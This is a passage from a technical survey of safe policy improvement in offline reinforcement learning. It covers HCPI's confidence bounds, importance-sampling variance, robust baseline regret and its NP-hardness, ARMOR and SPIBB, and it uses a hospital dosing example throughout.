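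Student's t-test gives the bound X̄ − t·σ/√n, where σ is the sample standard deviation of X and t is about 1.65 for large n and δ = 0.05. It assumes the sample mean is normally distributed, which is true only in the limit of many patients. In the example, the bound is −0.16, so the hospital would reject the double dose despite the estimate of 0.99.

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap draws 2,000 new datasets from the recorded values, with replacement, and computes the mean of each. Its bound is a low percentile of these means, near the fifth for δ = 0.05, adjusted for bias and skewness. This method is unrelated to the baseline bootstrapping in SPIBB. In the example, 13 per cent of the new datasets contain neither of the patients on the double dose and so have a mean of 0, which makes the bound 0.

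Only the concentration inequality holds exactly for a finite sample. Thomas and colleagues call HCPI safe when it uses the concentration inequality and semi-safe when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap. They compared the three on a gamma distribution, chosen because it has a long upper tail like that of weighted returns, with 20 to 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials. The concentration inequality never failed. The t-test failed in fewer than 5 per cent of trials when there were few samples and approached 5 per cent as the number of samples grew. The bootstrap stayed close to 5 per cent at every sample size. In a run with a million trials, Thomas found that the bootstrap's failure rate was slightly above the permitted rate.

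This comparison is mild because the gamma distribution has a skewness of only 1.4, whereas the weighted returns in the double-dose example have a skewness of about 18. Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate bounds by noting that all three bounds also assume the environment does not change between recording and deployment. Where it does change, the error from assuming normality may be minor by comparison. This argument is reasonable for advertising, where tastes shift within weeks, but it does not justify using an approximate bound in a hospital with stable conditions.

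### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the other

Like the earlier bound for a fixed value function, these bounds hold only for a policy chosen without looking at the data. Suppose an algorithm tests two policies on the same data, both worse than the baseline, and returns either one if it passes. Each passes by mistake with probability up to δ, so the algorithm's error probability can reach 2δ. With 20 independent tests at δ = 0.05, the error probability would be 64 per cent, and a search through a space of policies makes far more comparisons. Thomas likens the procedure to forming a hypothesis from an experiment and then testing it on the same measurements. When he tried the procedure, the error rates were much too high.

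HCPI therefore makes only one test, on data that played no part in the choice:

1. It puts a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. It searches for a candidate using the training set. For each policy it predicts the lower bound that the test set would give, by using the training set's values in the formula together with the size of the test set. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches ρ₋, it picks the one with the highest weighted importance sampling estimate. If there are none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.
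3. It computes the actual lower bound for this one candidate on the test set.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋, and otherwise reports no solution.

With this split, the candidate could come from any learning method. The search still matters, because a candidate that looks excellent on a small training set will often fail the test. To limit overfitting, a second version of HCPI considers only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and sets the new policy's share, α, by cross-validation. With α = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 will have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixture.

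In his dissertation, Thomas dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" because it wrongly suggested that the method improves the policy with high probability. A safe algorithm may keep the baseline instead.

### The experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI with δ = 0.05 and ρ₋ set to an estimate of the initial policy's return. One test problem was mountain car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With 50 recorded trajectories, the version with the concentration inequality never changed the policy. It found safe improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. The t-test version needed fewer trajectories, and the bootstrap version needed the fewest. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy.

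The second problem was a four-by-four grid in which every step gives a reward of −1. Thomas used a grid of this kind and started from a hand-made policy with a return of 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1. With 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy, and with 700, every version improved it.

They also ran Daedalus, an incremental algorithm that deploys each accepted policy, collects more trajectories with it and repeats the procedure. On mountain car with 200 trajectories and the approximate bounds, Daedalus reached a return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single application of HCPI, because better policies generate data that are more informative about still better ones. The third problem was choosing advertisements for visitors to a website, using data from a Fortune 20 company. The algorithm received up to 3,000 episodes in batches of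 50 to 500.

Daedalus wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases on mountain car and never on the grid or advertisement problems. The grid result comes from 100 runs, but the advertisement result comes from only ten, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 26 per cent.

The runs also included a variant, Daedalus2, that reuses old test data in later tests. This gives it more data per test, but the outcome of one test affects which policy collects the next batch and so affects the next candidate. The guarantee for the concentration inequality therefore covers Daedalus2 only up to its first change of policy.

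Even without this reuse, the risk adds up over repeated tests. The 2015 paper states that over k repetitions the probability of accepting at least one policy below ρ₋ is at most min(1, 2δ). Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to min(1, kδ), which his dissertation already had. With δ = 0.05 and 20 repetitions, the printed bound is 10 per cent, but the correct one is 100 per cent, which gives no guarantee. The true probability may be lower. If the tests were independent, it would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, here 64 per cent, but they share training data and no one had shown that this formula still applies. A hospital that wants an overall error probability of at most 5 per cent over 20 updates can run each test at δ = 0.0025.

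### Weights over long horizons

The weight is a product with one factor per step, so it can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Suppose there are two actions, and the candidate takes one of them with probability 0.9 and the baseline takes it with probability 0.5. A patient who receives this action on 20 days in a row has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. About 12 per cent of patients treated under the candidate would have this weight, but only about one in a million patients on record do. A typical patient on record receives the action on ten of the 20 days and has a weight of about 0.00004.

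For this pair of policies the mean of the squared weight is 1.64ᴴ after H steps. If every patient had a return of exactly 1, the hospital would need the following numbers of trajectories to estimate that return with a standard error of 0.1:

| Steps | Largest weight | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 357 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 2 million |
| 50 | 5.8 trillion | 5.5 trillion |

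*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the amount of data needed can grow at least in proportion to 2ᴴ. In its example, the baseline picks one of two actions at random, the candidate always chooses the first action, and the only reward is 1 for choosing the first action H times in a row. A recorded trajectory has a weighted return of 2ᴴ with probability 2⁻ᴴ and otherwise 0, so the variance of the estimate from n trajectories is (2ᴴ − 1)/n. Weighted importance sampling also needs about 2ᴴ trajectories, because it estimates 0 until the first rewarded trajectory appears and 1 from then on.

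This example proves the theorem but makes importance sampling look slightly worse than it should. One wrong action makes the reward unreachable, so most records contain no information about it, and a method with a transition model would do just as badly. The weakness specific to importance sampling appears when different trajectories return to the same state. If a patient's condition returns to normal every night, a model can pool the data from all the days, whereas the importance weight still multiplies the ratios from every past day, even though what happened on those days no longer affects the patient.

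Guo and colleagues exploit this structure in several ways, one of which uses fixed routines called options. If both policies choose among the same options, each at least J steps long, and differ only in how often they choose each one, the worst-case variance over H steps falls from the order of 2ᴴ to 2^(H/J). With 20 steps and five-step options, it falls from about a million to 16. On a simulated taxi with noisy location readings, options of up to three steps reduced the mean squared error roughly tenfold.

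One can also drop some of the factors. Split the weight into W₁ for early steps and W₂ for recent ones, where W₁ has an expected value of 1. Then

E[W₁W₂r] = E[W₂r] + Cov(W₁, W₂r),

so leaving out W₁ causes a bias equal to the covariance, which is zero if the early actions have no bearing on the later reward. Their algorithm INCRIS estimates both this bias and the variance, and keeps for each reward the number of recent factors that minimises the estimated squared error. They tested it on a process with fifty weakly linked episodes, modelled on diabetes treatment, where a patient's blood sugar in the morning depends on the evening before. INCRIS had about a tenth of the mean squared error of the other estimators or less. But its estimate can be biased for any finite dataset, and the concentration inequality in HCPI would then bound the wrong number. The gain in accuracy does not carry over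 to the exact guarantee.

Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance weights only to correct its errors. This works well if the model is good, because large weights then multiply small errors. Guo and colleagues point out that over long horizons, such estimators still either have high variance or rely on the model alone, whose bias may be large.

### Bounding the difference and testing several candidates

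HCPI compares the candidate with the fixed number ρ₋. If ρ₋ is an estimate of the baseline's return that is too low, a policy worse than the baseline can pass. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) criticise HCPI for ignoring the uncertainty in this estimate, and they bound the difference between the two policies' returns directly. Methods with a robust model make a similar comparison when they evaluate both policies under the same possible model.

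When the baseline generated the trajectories, the expected value of (w(τ) − 1)R(τ) is ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π_b, P*), so the hospital can test whether its lower bound on this difference is above zero. If returns lie between 0 and 1, (w(τ) − 1)R(τ) is never below −1, so adding 1 makes it nonnegative and the exact concentration inequality applies to it as well.

The gain in precision is large when the policies are similar. Suppose the candidate gives the double dose to 2 per cent of patients instead of 1 per cent. The standard deviation per patient is 0.49 for the weighted return but 0.055 for the difference, because nearly every patient's weight is close to 1. The hospital therefore needs about one eightieth as many patients for the same precision.

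Testing only one candidate is also wasteful. HCPI picks it using a fifth of the data, and if the choice is unlucky, the whole test set is used on a policy that fails. Several candidates can be tested if the bounds account for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction for five candidates tests each at δ/5. At δ = 0.05, this raises the critical value in a normal approximation from 1.64 to 2.33, so a candidate's estimated gain must be about 41 per cent larger to pass.

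Cho and colleagues use a smaller correction than Bonferroni's for threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. Neighbouring cutoffs treat almost the same people, so their tests tend to err together, and the chance of at least one error is well below the Bonferroni bound. They simulate the joint distribution of the estimates to find the right critical value. Their algorithm starts with the cutoff most likely to pass and adds more ambitious ones as long as all are still predicted to pass.

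At a permitted error of 5 per cent, their methods found improvements more than twice as often as HCPI with a t-test on two synthetic problems, and about 50 per cent more often on data from 33,797 French job seekers. HCPI with a finite-sample bound found none, but this makes exact bounds look weaker than they are, because for that comparison they replaced the truncated inequality with Hoeffding's. They had also adapted HCPI to bound the difference from the baseline, so their advantage over the t-test version comes from doubly robust estimates and better selection rather than from comparing the policies directly. In another simulation, no cutoff was better than the baseline, and adopting the one with the highest estimate led to a worse policy more than 80 per cent of the time. All the methods with a safety test stayed below their permitted error.

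In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2026, first published in 2025), Sawarni, Jin and colleagues generate candidates by letting a policy abstain. For each patient, the policy can treat, not treat or abstain, and abstaining earns the average outcome of the other two choices plus a small bonus. The algorithm finds the best policy on half of its training data, collects others that do almost as well, and makes each abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half to choose among these abstaining policies. To obtain a safe policy, they replace each abstention with the baseline's action, much as SPIBB does for sequences of decisions. A larger bonus causes more abstentions, which keeps the candidate closer to the baseline. They try five bonuses from 0 to 0.2 in increasing order, with a Bonferroni correction, and return the first candidate whose lower bound on improvement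 over the baseline is above zero.

In simulations with a permitted error of 5 per cent, the error rate stayed within the limit. Testing the single policy with the highest estimated return worked better than the abstention method with 500 patients or fewer, but from 1,000 patients onwards the abstention method improved on the baseline most often and by the largest amount. Sawarni and colleagues also prove that the shortfall against the best policy in the class shrinks like 1/n, instead of the usual 1/√n. However, this result counts the bonus for each abstention, so it does not apply to the final policy, which uses the baseline wherever the method abstains.

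The results of Cho and colleagues and Sawarni and colleagues all concern a single choice between two treatments per person, and their safety tests rely on normal approximations. With one decision, the weight has only one factor, so it cannot exceed 10 if the baseline gives each treatment at least 10 per cent of the time. The formula for the difference also applies unchanged to sequences of decisions, as do the corrections for multiple tests, which do not depend on how each bound is obtained. The higher success rates may not carry over to sequences, because over 20 steps the same 10 per cent would allow a weight of 10²⁰.

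## Comparing the new policy and the baseline under the same possible model

Importance weights become useless over long horizons, so a hospital that treats patients for months has to use a transition model instead. The uncertainty set Ξ contains the true model P* with probability at least 1 − δ, so whatever holds for every model in Ξ holds for P* with at least that probability. It is hard to choose the condition a policy must meet under every model, because the usual one is so strict that good policies fail it.

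### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP scores a policy π by its lowest return under any model in the set Ξ. The aim is to find the policy that maximises min_ξ ρ(π, ξ), where ρ(π, ξ) is the return of π under model ξ. This is like a game in which the hospital commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the transition probabilities.

In Ξ, the error at one state-action pair places no restriction on the error at any other. This property, known as rectangularity, lets us find the worst case one pair at a time. The recursion for the value function becomes

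V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ · min_p Σ_s' p(s')V(s') ],

where the minimum is over all distributions p within an L1 distance e(s,a) of P̂(·|s,a). Suppose a dose has left patients better, unchanged or worse with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these conditions have values of 10, 6 and 0, and e is 0.2. The least favourable distribution moves half of e, or 0.1, from the best condition to the worst, which lowers the expected value from 6.8 to 5.8. With more next states, one sorts them by value and takes probability from the top until half of e is used up.

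The tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes rectangularity as, in a precise sense, the minimal assumption under which dynamic programming can compute optimal policies. But the assumption is pessimistic, because the worst case combines the most damaging error at every state-action pair.

### Worst case against best case

The standard way to obtain safety from Ξ is to require

min_ξ ρ(π, ξ) ≥ max_ξ ρ(π_b, ξ).

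A policy that passes this test is safe if P* lies in Ξ, because the policy's true return is at least the left side and the baseline's true return is at most the right side. But the two sides usually come from different models, and at most one of those models can be the true one. For example, if the baseline's return is −10 under one model in Ξ and 10 under another, the baseline fails the test even when it is compared with itself.

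Petrik and colleagues show the consequence in a two-state example. In the first state, the model is exact and the baseline's action is worth 1 less than the best action. In the second state, the baseline already takes the best action, but the data don't determine whether its outcome is worth 10 or −10. The new policy differs from the baseline only in the first state.

| | Return under ξ₁ | Return under ξ₂ |
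|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The new policy is better by 1 whichever model is true. But the standard test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, so the hospital keeps the baseline. The hospital would keep it even if the new policy's advantage in the first state were 19, because the new policy's worst return would be 9, still less than 10. With a wide enough range of outcomes in the second state, the test can reject an improvement of any size.

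The test also applies to the policy as a whole. In *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, an earlier version of this work, Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015) consider a system with two separate parts, one modelled precisely and the other imprecisely. For example, two hospital wards might have equal numbers of patients. In the first, the old protocol has a recovery rate of 0.60 and a new one 0.70, each known to within 0.02. In the second, the old protocol's rate could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. The sensible policy is to adopt the new protocol in the first ward and leave the second unchanged. This policy raises the overall recovery rate by at least 0.03 under every possible model, but it fails the standard test because its worst overall rate, 0.49, is below the baseline's best, 0.76.

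### Maximising the worst-case difference

Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate both policies under the same model and look for

π_S = argmax_π min_ξ ( ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ).

The largest shortfall against the baseline under any one model is the robust baseline regret, and π_S minimises it. If P* lies in Ξ, the proof that π_S is safe takes three lines:

ρ(π_S, P*) − ρ(π_b, P*) ≥ min_ξ ( ρ(π_S, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ), because P* is one of the models in Ξ;

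= max_π min_ξ ( ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ), by the definition of π_S;

≥ min_ξ ( ρ(π_b, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ) = 0, because the baseline is itself one of the candidates.

The argument does not need a margin ζ or a separate test. The hospital also does not have to split its data, because Ξ covers every policy at once. The hospital must know the baseline's action probabilities but not the baseline's return.

The improvement over the standard test comes entirely from state-action pairs that both policies use. An error in the model at such a pair affects both returns, and the effects cancel to the extent that both policies reach the pair equally often. Where the policies take different actions, rectangularity allows the worst case to combine the lowest value consistent with the data for the new action with the highest for the baseline's action. If the two policies never took the same action in the same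 state, the worst-case difference would equal the gap between the two sides of the standard test. The objective therefore favours policies that differ from the baseline only where the data are good.

We can write down the solution when there is only one decision to make. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), the data only narrow a treatment's effect on each kind of patient to an interval, because doctors may have acted on information missing from the record. The optimal rule keeps the baseline's decision for any kind of patient whose interval contains zero. With a sequence of decisions, changing the decision in one state alters how often patients reach the others, so the hospital cannot choose the decision for each state separately.

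"Regret" more often means the shortfall against the best policy for each model. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give a dynamic programming method that exactly minimises the worst-case regret when the uncertainties are independent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that neither this objective nor the one measured against the baseline is a special case of the other, because the baseline is fixed and the best policy changes with the model. A policy that minimises worst-case regret against the best policy can still do worse than the baseline. Suppose the best attainable return is 10 under each of two models, the baseline earns 9 under the first and 2 under the second, and an alternative earns 6 under both. The alternative has the smaller worst-case regret, 4 instead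 of 8, but it earns 3 less than the baseline if the first model is true.

### When only a randomised policy guarantees a gain

In a robust MDP with a rectangular set, some deterministic policy is always optimal because the recursion picks one best action in each state. This is not always true once we subtract the baseline's return. In the second example by Petrik and colleagues, the baseline takes action a₁ in the first state, which leads to a further choice under ξ₁ and ends the process under ξ₂. Any sensible new policy improves that later choice, so only the choice in the first state remains to be decided.

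| Action in the first state | Return under ξ₁ | Return under ξ₂ | Gain under ξ₁ | Gain under ξ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | – | – |

Each action gains something under one model and nothing under the other, so no deterministic policy guarantees a gain. A policy that takes a₁ with probability p gains p under ξ₁ and 1 − p under ξ₂. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2, where the policy gains 1/2 under both models. Searching only deterministic policies can therefore lose the entire guaranteed improvement.

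The hedge works because the hospital fixes only the odds in advance, and the model does not depend on the result of each patient's coin flip. A manager who objects to treating identical patients differently would have to accept a guaranteed gain of zero.

### A bound on the loss against the best policy

Safety alone would allow π_S to be no better than the baseline. Theorem 5 of Petrik and colleagues limits how far it can fall short of the best policy in the true environment, π*:

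ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_S, P*) ≤ 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · ( Σ_s u*(s)e*(s) + Σ_s u_b(s)e_b(s) ).

Here u*(s) and u_b(s) are the shares of discounted time that π* and the baseline spend in state s of the true environment, and e*(s) and e_b(s) are the model errors for the actions they take there. The new policy's loss also never exceeds the baseline's.

The proof compares guaranteed and true improvements. The policy π_S has the largest guaranteed improvement of all policies, so its guaranteed improvement is at least as large as that of π*. The guaranteed improvement of π* is below its true improvement by at most the total of the two sums, one for the effect of model errors on the return of π* and the other for their effect on the baseline's return.

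Because of the weights, errors affect the bound only at states and actions that at least one of these two policies visits. The effects of a treatment that neither policy would give can be completely unknown without changing the bound, whereas the corresponding bound for the policy that is optimal in P̂ depends on the largest error anywhere. If the baseline collected the data, its own sum tends to be small, and the bound then depends mainly on how well the data cover what the best policy would do.

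The bound is numerically as loose as other bounds based on the L1 distance. In the running example it is 760 × 0.2 = 152, although no two returns differ by more than 40. Bringing it below 40 would take about 72,000 observations of each pair.

The theorem also does not show that the new objective is better than the standard test, since Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound for the algorithm that uses that test. The bounds are the same because one step in the proof replaces the worst-case difference with the worst return of π* minus the best return of the baseline, which discards the cancellation. The support for the new objective therefore comes from the examples and the experiments.

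### Why the exact solution is hard to compute

Finding the worst model in Ξ for a single policy is easy because it is an ordinary decision problem in which the adversary's actions are the permitted transition probabilities. When the objective is the difference between two policies' returns, the adversary must use the same probabilities to lower the new policy's return and raise the baseline's. A next state that lowers the new policy's return may lower the baseline's just as much, and the adversary can no longer choose the probabilities for each state separately.

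Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by encoding the satisfiability problem in it. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables makes a logical formula true, for example (a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b). In the encoding, the choice of next state at some states sets a variable to true or false, and at others it sets the value of one occurrence of a variable in a clause. The two policies lead to different transitions through these states. The difference in their returns reaches its lowest possible value, −2, only if all the choices are consistent and satisfy every clause. Computing the worst-case difference is therefore enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The proof holds even when the new policy is fixed, so checking a proposed policy exactly is also NP-hard.

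The last step of the printed proof, which extends the result to the search over policies, has a gap. It uses two policies that take different actions in every state and assumes that one choice by the adversary applies to both actions. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose separately for each action, so the encoding would no longer work. Adding intermediate states apparently closes the gap. Both policies would then take the same action wherever the adversary has a choice and differ only at the next state, where the transitions are known.

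The problem becomes tractable if the hospital knows exactly what happens under the baseline, so that e(s, π_b(s)) = 0 in every state. The baseline's return is then the same under every model in Ξ, so subtracting it does not change which policy is best. The hospital can therefore solve an ordinary robust MDP, which takes polynomial time. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the same equivalence for single decisions about pre-trial risk assessment, where the data identify the value of the existing rule.

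The comparison also poses no difficulty when only the rewards are uncertain. With known transitions, one can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and its advantage over the baseline is linear in these frequencies. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) solves such a problem by linear programming, with a human demonstrator as the baseline, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces the linear program with gradient steps. When the transitions are uncertain, this simplification no longer applies because the frequencies depend on the model.

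### Three approximations

The main approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues works as if the tractable case applied. It takes a deterministic baseline, sets the model error to zero at every action the baseline takes, keeps e(s,a) everywhere else, and solves the resulting robust MDP. They justify this on the grounds that the baseline often generated the data, so the data should cover its actions well, and that errors in its transitions often affect both policies alike.

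Neither reason is a guarantee, because P* may lie outside the reduced set. Suppose the baseline has a recovery rate of 0.6 in one ward, and the hospital knows it can always transfer patients to a second ward instead. The record shows only two patients on the baseline's treatment in the second ward, and both recovered, although the true rate there is 0.3. The algorithm treats the estimated rate of 1.00 as exact and transfers everybody. The error does not cancel when the two policies are compared, because the new policy sends far more patients to the second ward than the baseline does. Under the exact objective, a recovery rate of zero would still be possible after two observations, so the hospital would not transfer anyone.

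The robust-MDP algorithm keeps the full set Ξ. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case return, applies the standard test to it and returns the baseline if it fails. This is safe, because

max_π min_ξ ( ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ) ≥ max_π min_ξ ρ(π, ξ) − max_ξ ρ(π_b, ξ),

and the algorithm changes the policy only if the right side is positive.

The reward-adjusted MDP avoids the inner minimisation by keeping P̂ and lowering the rewards to

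r(s,a) − γR_max/(1 − γ) · e(s,a).

The penalty is the largest loss in return that a model error at this pair could cause in one step. A policy's return in the adjusted problem is therefore a lower bound on its true return, and the algorithm compares this bound with the baseline's best return in Ξ. In the running example, the penalty is 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 per step, more than the largest reward. No policy can have an adjusted return above −18, so a new policy passes only if the baseline is close to the worst possible policy. The penalty is this large because it is calculated as if a state with the highest conceivable value could be reached from every state. Petrik and colleagues prove that the adjusted return never exceeds the worst-case return in Ξ, so a policy that passes with adjusted rewards also passes the robust test.

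| Method | What it maximises | Test before a change | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust baseline regret | Worst-case difference from the baseline | None | Safe | NP-hard |
| Approximate algorithm | Worst-case return, with no error at the baseline's actions | None | None | Polynomial |
| Robust MDP | Worst-case return | Worst return above the baseline's best | Safe | Polynomial |
| Reward-adjusted MDP | Return in P̂ with penalties | Adjusted return above the baseline's best | Safe | That of an ordinary MDP |

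### The grid and battery experiments

Petrik and colleagues compared the three approximations with the policy optimal in P̂. Their grid problem models customers of a website. Its 12 columns are stages of the visit, and its 3 rows are states such as overall satisfaction. Rewards depend only on the column and range from −3 to 5. Moving left or right fails with a probability of 0.9 in the first row but only 0.2 or 0.3 in the others, so it is better to improve a customer's satisfaction first. The baseline is the best policy that ignores the row, so it doesn't account for this difference. The data came from a uniformly random policy.

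Averaged over 40 runs, the approximate algorithm improved considerably on the baseline even with few samples, where it also did much better than the other methods. The optimal policy for P̂ could be significantly worse than the baseline when samples were scarce, and the reward-adjusted MDP was extremely conservative. A random policy had collected the data, so the baseline's transitions were no better known than any others, and the first of the two reasons given for the algorithm's success does not apply here.

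The second problem is battery trading, where only the price movements are uncertain. The baseline solves a simplified problem with three price levels instead of ten. High prices are rare in the data, so the uncertainty varies widely between states. Over 5 runs, the approximate algorithm had the best average result in most cases. Price movements do not depend on the operator's actions, but the algorithm, taken literally, treats the next price as known if the operator follows the baseline and as uncertain otherwise. This is inconsistent, but it usefully penalises departures from the baseline at rarely observed prices.

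These experiments provide evidence of average improvement but little evidence about safety. Petrik and colleagues describe the grid results as reliably safe but plot only means. Even if none of the 40 runs had produced a policy worse than the baseline, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7 per cent, or up to 45 per cent for 5 runs.

### The objections of Laroche and colleagues

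Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm out of their benchmark for three reasons, one of which is that it turns into Basic RL, which treats P̂ as the true model, if the baseline gives every action a positive probability, as it did in all their experiments. This is correct if the algorithm is extended by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline might take. The estimate for the double dose, which comes from two lucky patients, would then count as exact. One could instead set the error to zero only for the baseline's usual action, but then the baseline's return would again vary with the model, and the problem would no longer be an ordinary robust MDP.

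Petrik and colleagues assumed a deterministic baseline, so the objection does not apply to their experiments. But if a deterministic baseline collected all the data, the data include no other actions, and learning about those actions requires outside knowledge. The algorithm therefore suits a fairly narrow set of cases, where the baseline is deterministic and information about other actions comes from another source. That source was the random policy in the grid experiment and the physics of charging in the battery problem.

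Laroche and colleagues also object that the algorithm needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee, which always failed in their experiments. This is the most serious of the three objections, because the L1 bound on a return is nearly useless even with the running example's half a million transitions.

Testing the worst-case difference exactly would be fairer, but it is NP-hard. When horizons are short, a hospital could instead test the candidate policy by importance sampling on held-out trajectories.

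The robust and reward-adjusted algorithms failed the same test every time, so both would always have returned the baseline if the test had been applied. Laroche and colleagues report how the policies performed without the test. Those results don't count against the guarantee, but they reveal a good deal about worst-case planning without a baseline for comparison. On the five-by-five grid, the robust policies stayed in the middle, where data were plentiful and the model error was small, and never headed for the goal. The reward-adjusted MDP did very well on average with a penalty coefficient of 0.003, though some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. It behaved like Basic RL at 0.002 or lower and like the robust MDP at 0.004 or higher.

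Their remaining objection is that the algorithm takes so much computation that its safety is hard to measure over many runs except on simple tasks. This is not convincing for small problems. Chow and colleagues estimate that robust value iteration takes about |S| log |S| times as long as ordinary value iteration, or roughly 80 times as long with 25 states. Laroche and colleagues ran a robust-MDP solver in the same benchmark, with 100,000 repetitions, and the approximate algorithm solves the same kind of problem with different error bounds. The objection is stronger for problems with thousands of states.

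### Later algorithms for the same objective

One route to better algorithms is to reformulate the comparison as a single decision process with two copies of the environment. A fair coin flip determines which copy a patient enters. The new policy acts in the first copy, and the baseline acts in the second, where all rewards change sign. The expected return of this process is half the difference between the two policies' expected returns. Because the transition probabilities must be the same in both copies, the uncertainty set is no longer rectangular, and methods for non-rectangular robust MDPs apply in principle.

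*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) gives two methods for finding the worst model for a given policy. A randomised search finds it exactly but inefficiently, and a faster gradient method has an error that grows as the uncertainty set becomes less rectangular. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result does not apply to certain sets bounded by a norm, and derives an efficient method for them. That result does not carry over directly to comparing two policies under the same model, because tying together the two policies' copies of the model is a different restriction.

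*ARMOR* (adversarial model for offline reinforcement learning, 2022) uses the same max-min objective but replaces Ξ with the set of all models in a chosen class that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. A parameter α sets how much worse the fit may be. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) repeats the three-line safety argument for this set. The argument holds for any α large enough that the set includes the true model, so setting α larger than necessary can reduce the improvement but doesn't affect safety. The paper's theorem gives the required size of α only up to an unspecified constant, and it assumes that the chosen class contains the true model.

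The data can come from a policy other than the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells, where the left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives a reward of 1. All the recorded trajectories go left, while the baseline goes right. A method that relies only on the data would learn to go left. Under the max-min objective, the learned policy must go right, because the baseline reaches the larger reward in one of the models consistent with the data, and a policy that went left would do worse than the baseline in that model.

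Their bound on the loss against another policy has the same form as Theorem 5, with one term for how well the data cover that policy and one for how well the data cover the baseline. But the exact problem is still hard. The version of ARMOR they run trains neural networks by gradient steps on a relaxed form of the game, and the safety proof applies only to an exact solution.

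## Keeping the baseline's action probabilities where data are scarce

Minimising robust baseline regret tends to produce policies that depart from the baseline only where the data are good, but computing the exact minimum is NP-hard. Laroche and colleagues' algorithm, SPIBB, imposes the same behaviour with a simple rule. The user chooses a count threshold N∧, and any state-action pair with fewer than N∧ observations is bootstrapped, which means the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The policy can redistribute only the probability that the baseline gives to well-observed actions.

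In the example with two doses, a threshold of 10 makes the double dose a bootstrapped action. The new policy gives it to 1 per cent of patients, as the doctors did, and the two lucky recoveries do not affect that figure.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by how they use uncertainty. Some lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, as the reward-adjusted MDP does, while others, including SPIBB, restrict the set of policies. A count threshold can be used in either way. R-MIN, which Scholl and colleagues adapted from an exploration algorithm, assigns the lowest value any policy could have to every state-action pair whose count is at or below the threshold. Under R-MIN, the hospital would stop giving the double dose altogether, whereas under SPIBB it would keep giving it as often as before.

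### The algorithm on a state with four actions

SPIBB first builds the estimated model P̂ and lists the bootstrapped pairs. Starting from the baseline, it then repeats two steps until the policy stops changing:

1. It computes Q(s,a) in the estimated model, which is the value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.
2. In each state, it gives every bootstrapped action its baseline probability and gives all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest Q.

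Laroche and colleagues illustrate the second step with a state that has four actions, of which a₁ and a₄ are bootstrapped.

| Action | Observations | Baseline probability | Estimated value | Strict version | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | Too few | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | Enough | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | Enough | 0.3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a₄ | Too few | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

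The strict version, Π_b-SPIBB, leaves a₁ at 0.1 and a₄ at 0.2. The baseline gives the two well-observed actions, a₂ and a₃, a total probability of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Π_b-SPIBB assigns all of it to a₃, which has the higher estimated value of the two. Action a₄ has the highest estimated value overall, but that estimate rests on too few observations to justify taking a₄ more often. The estimated value of the state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0. Basic RL would always choose a₄ and estimate the state's value at 4.0.

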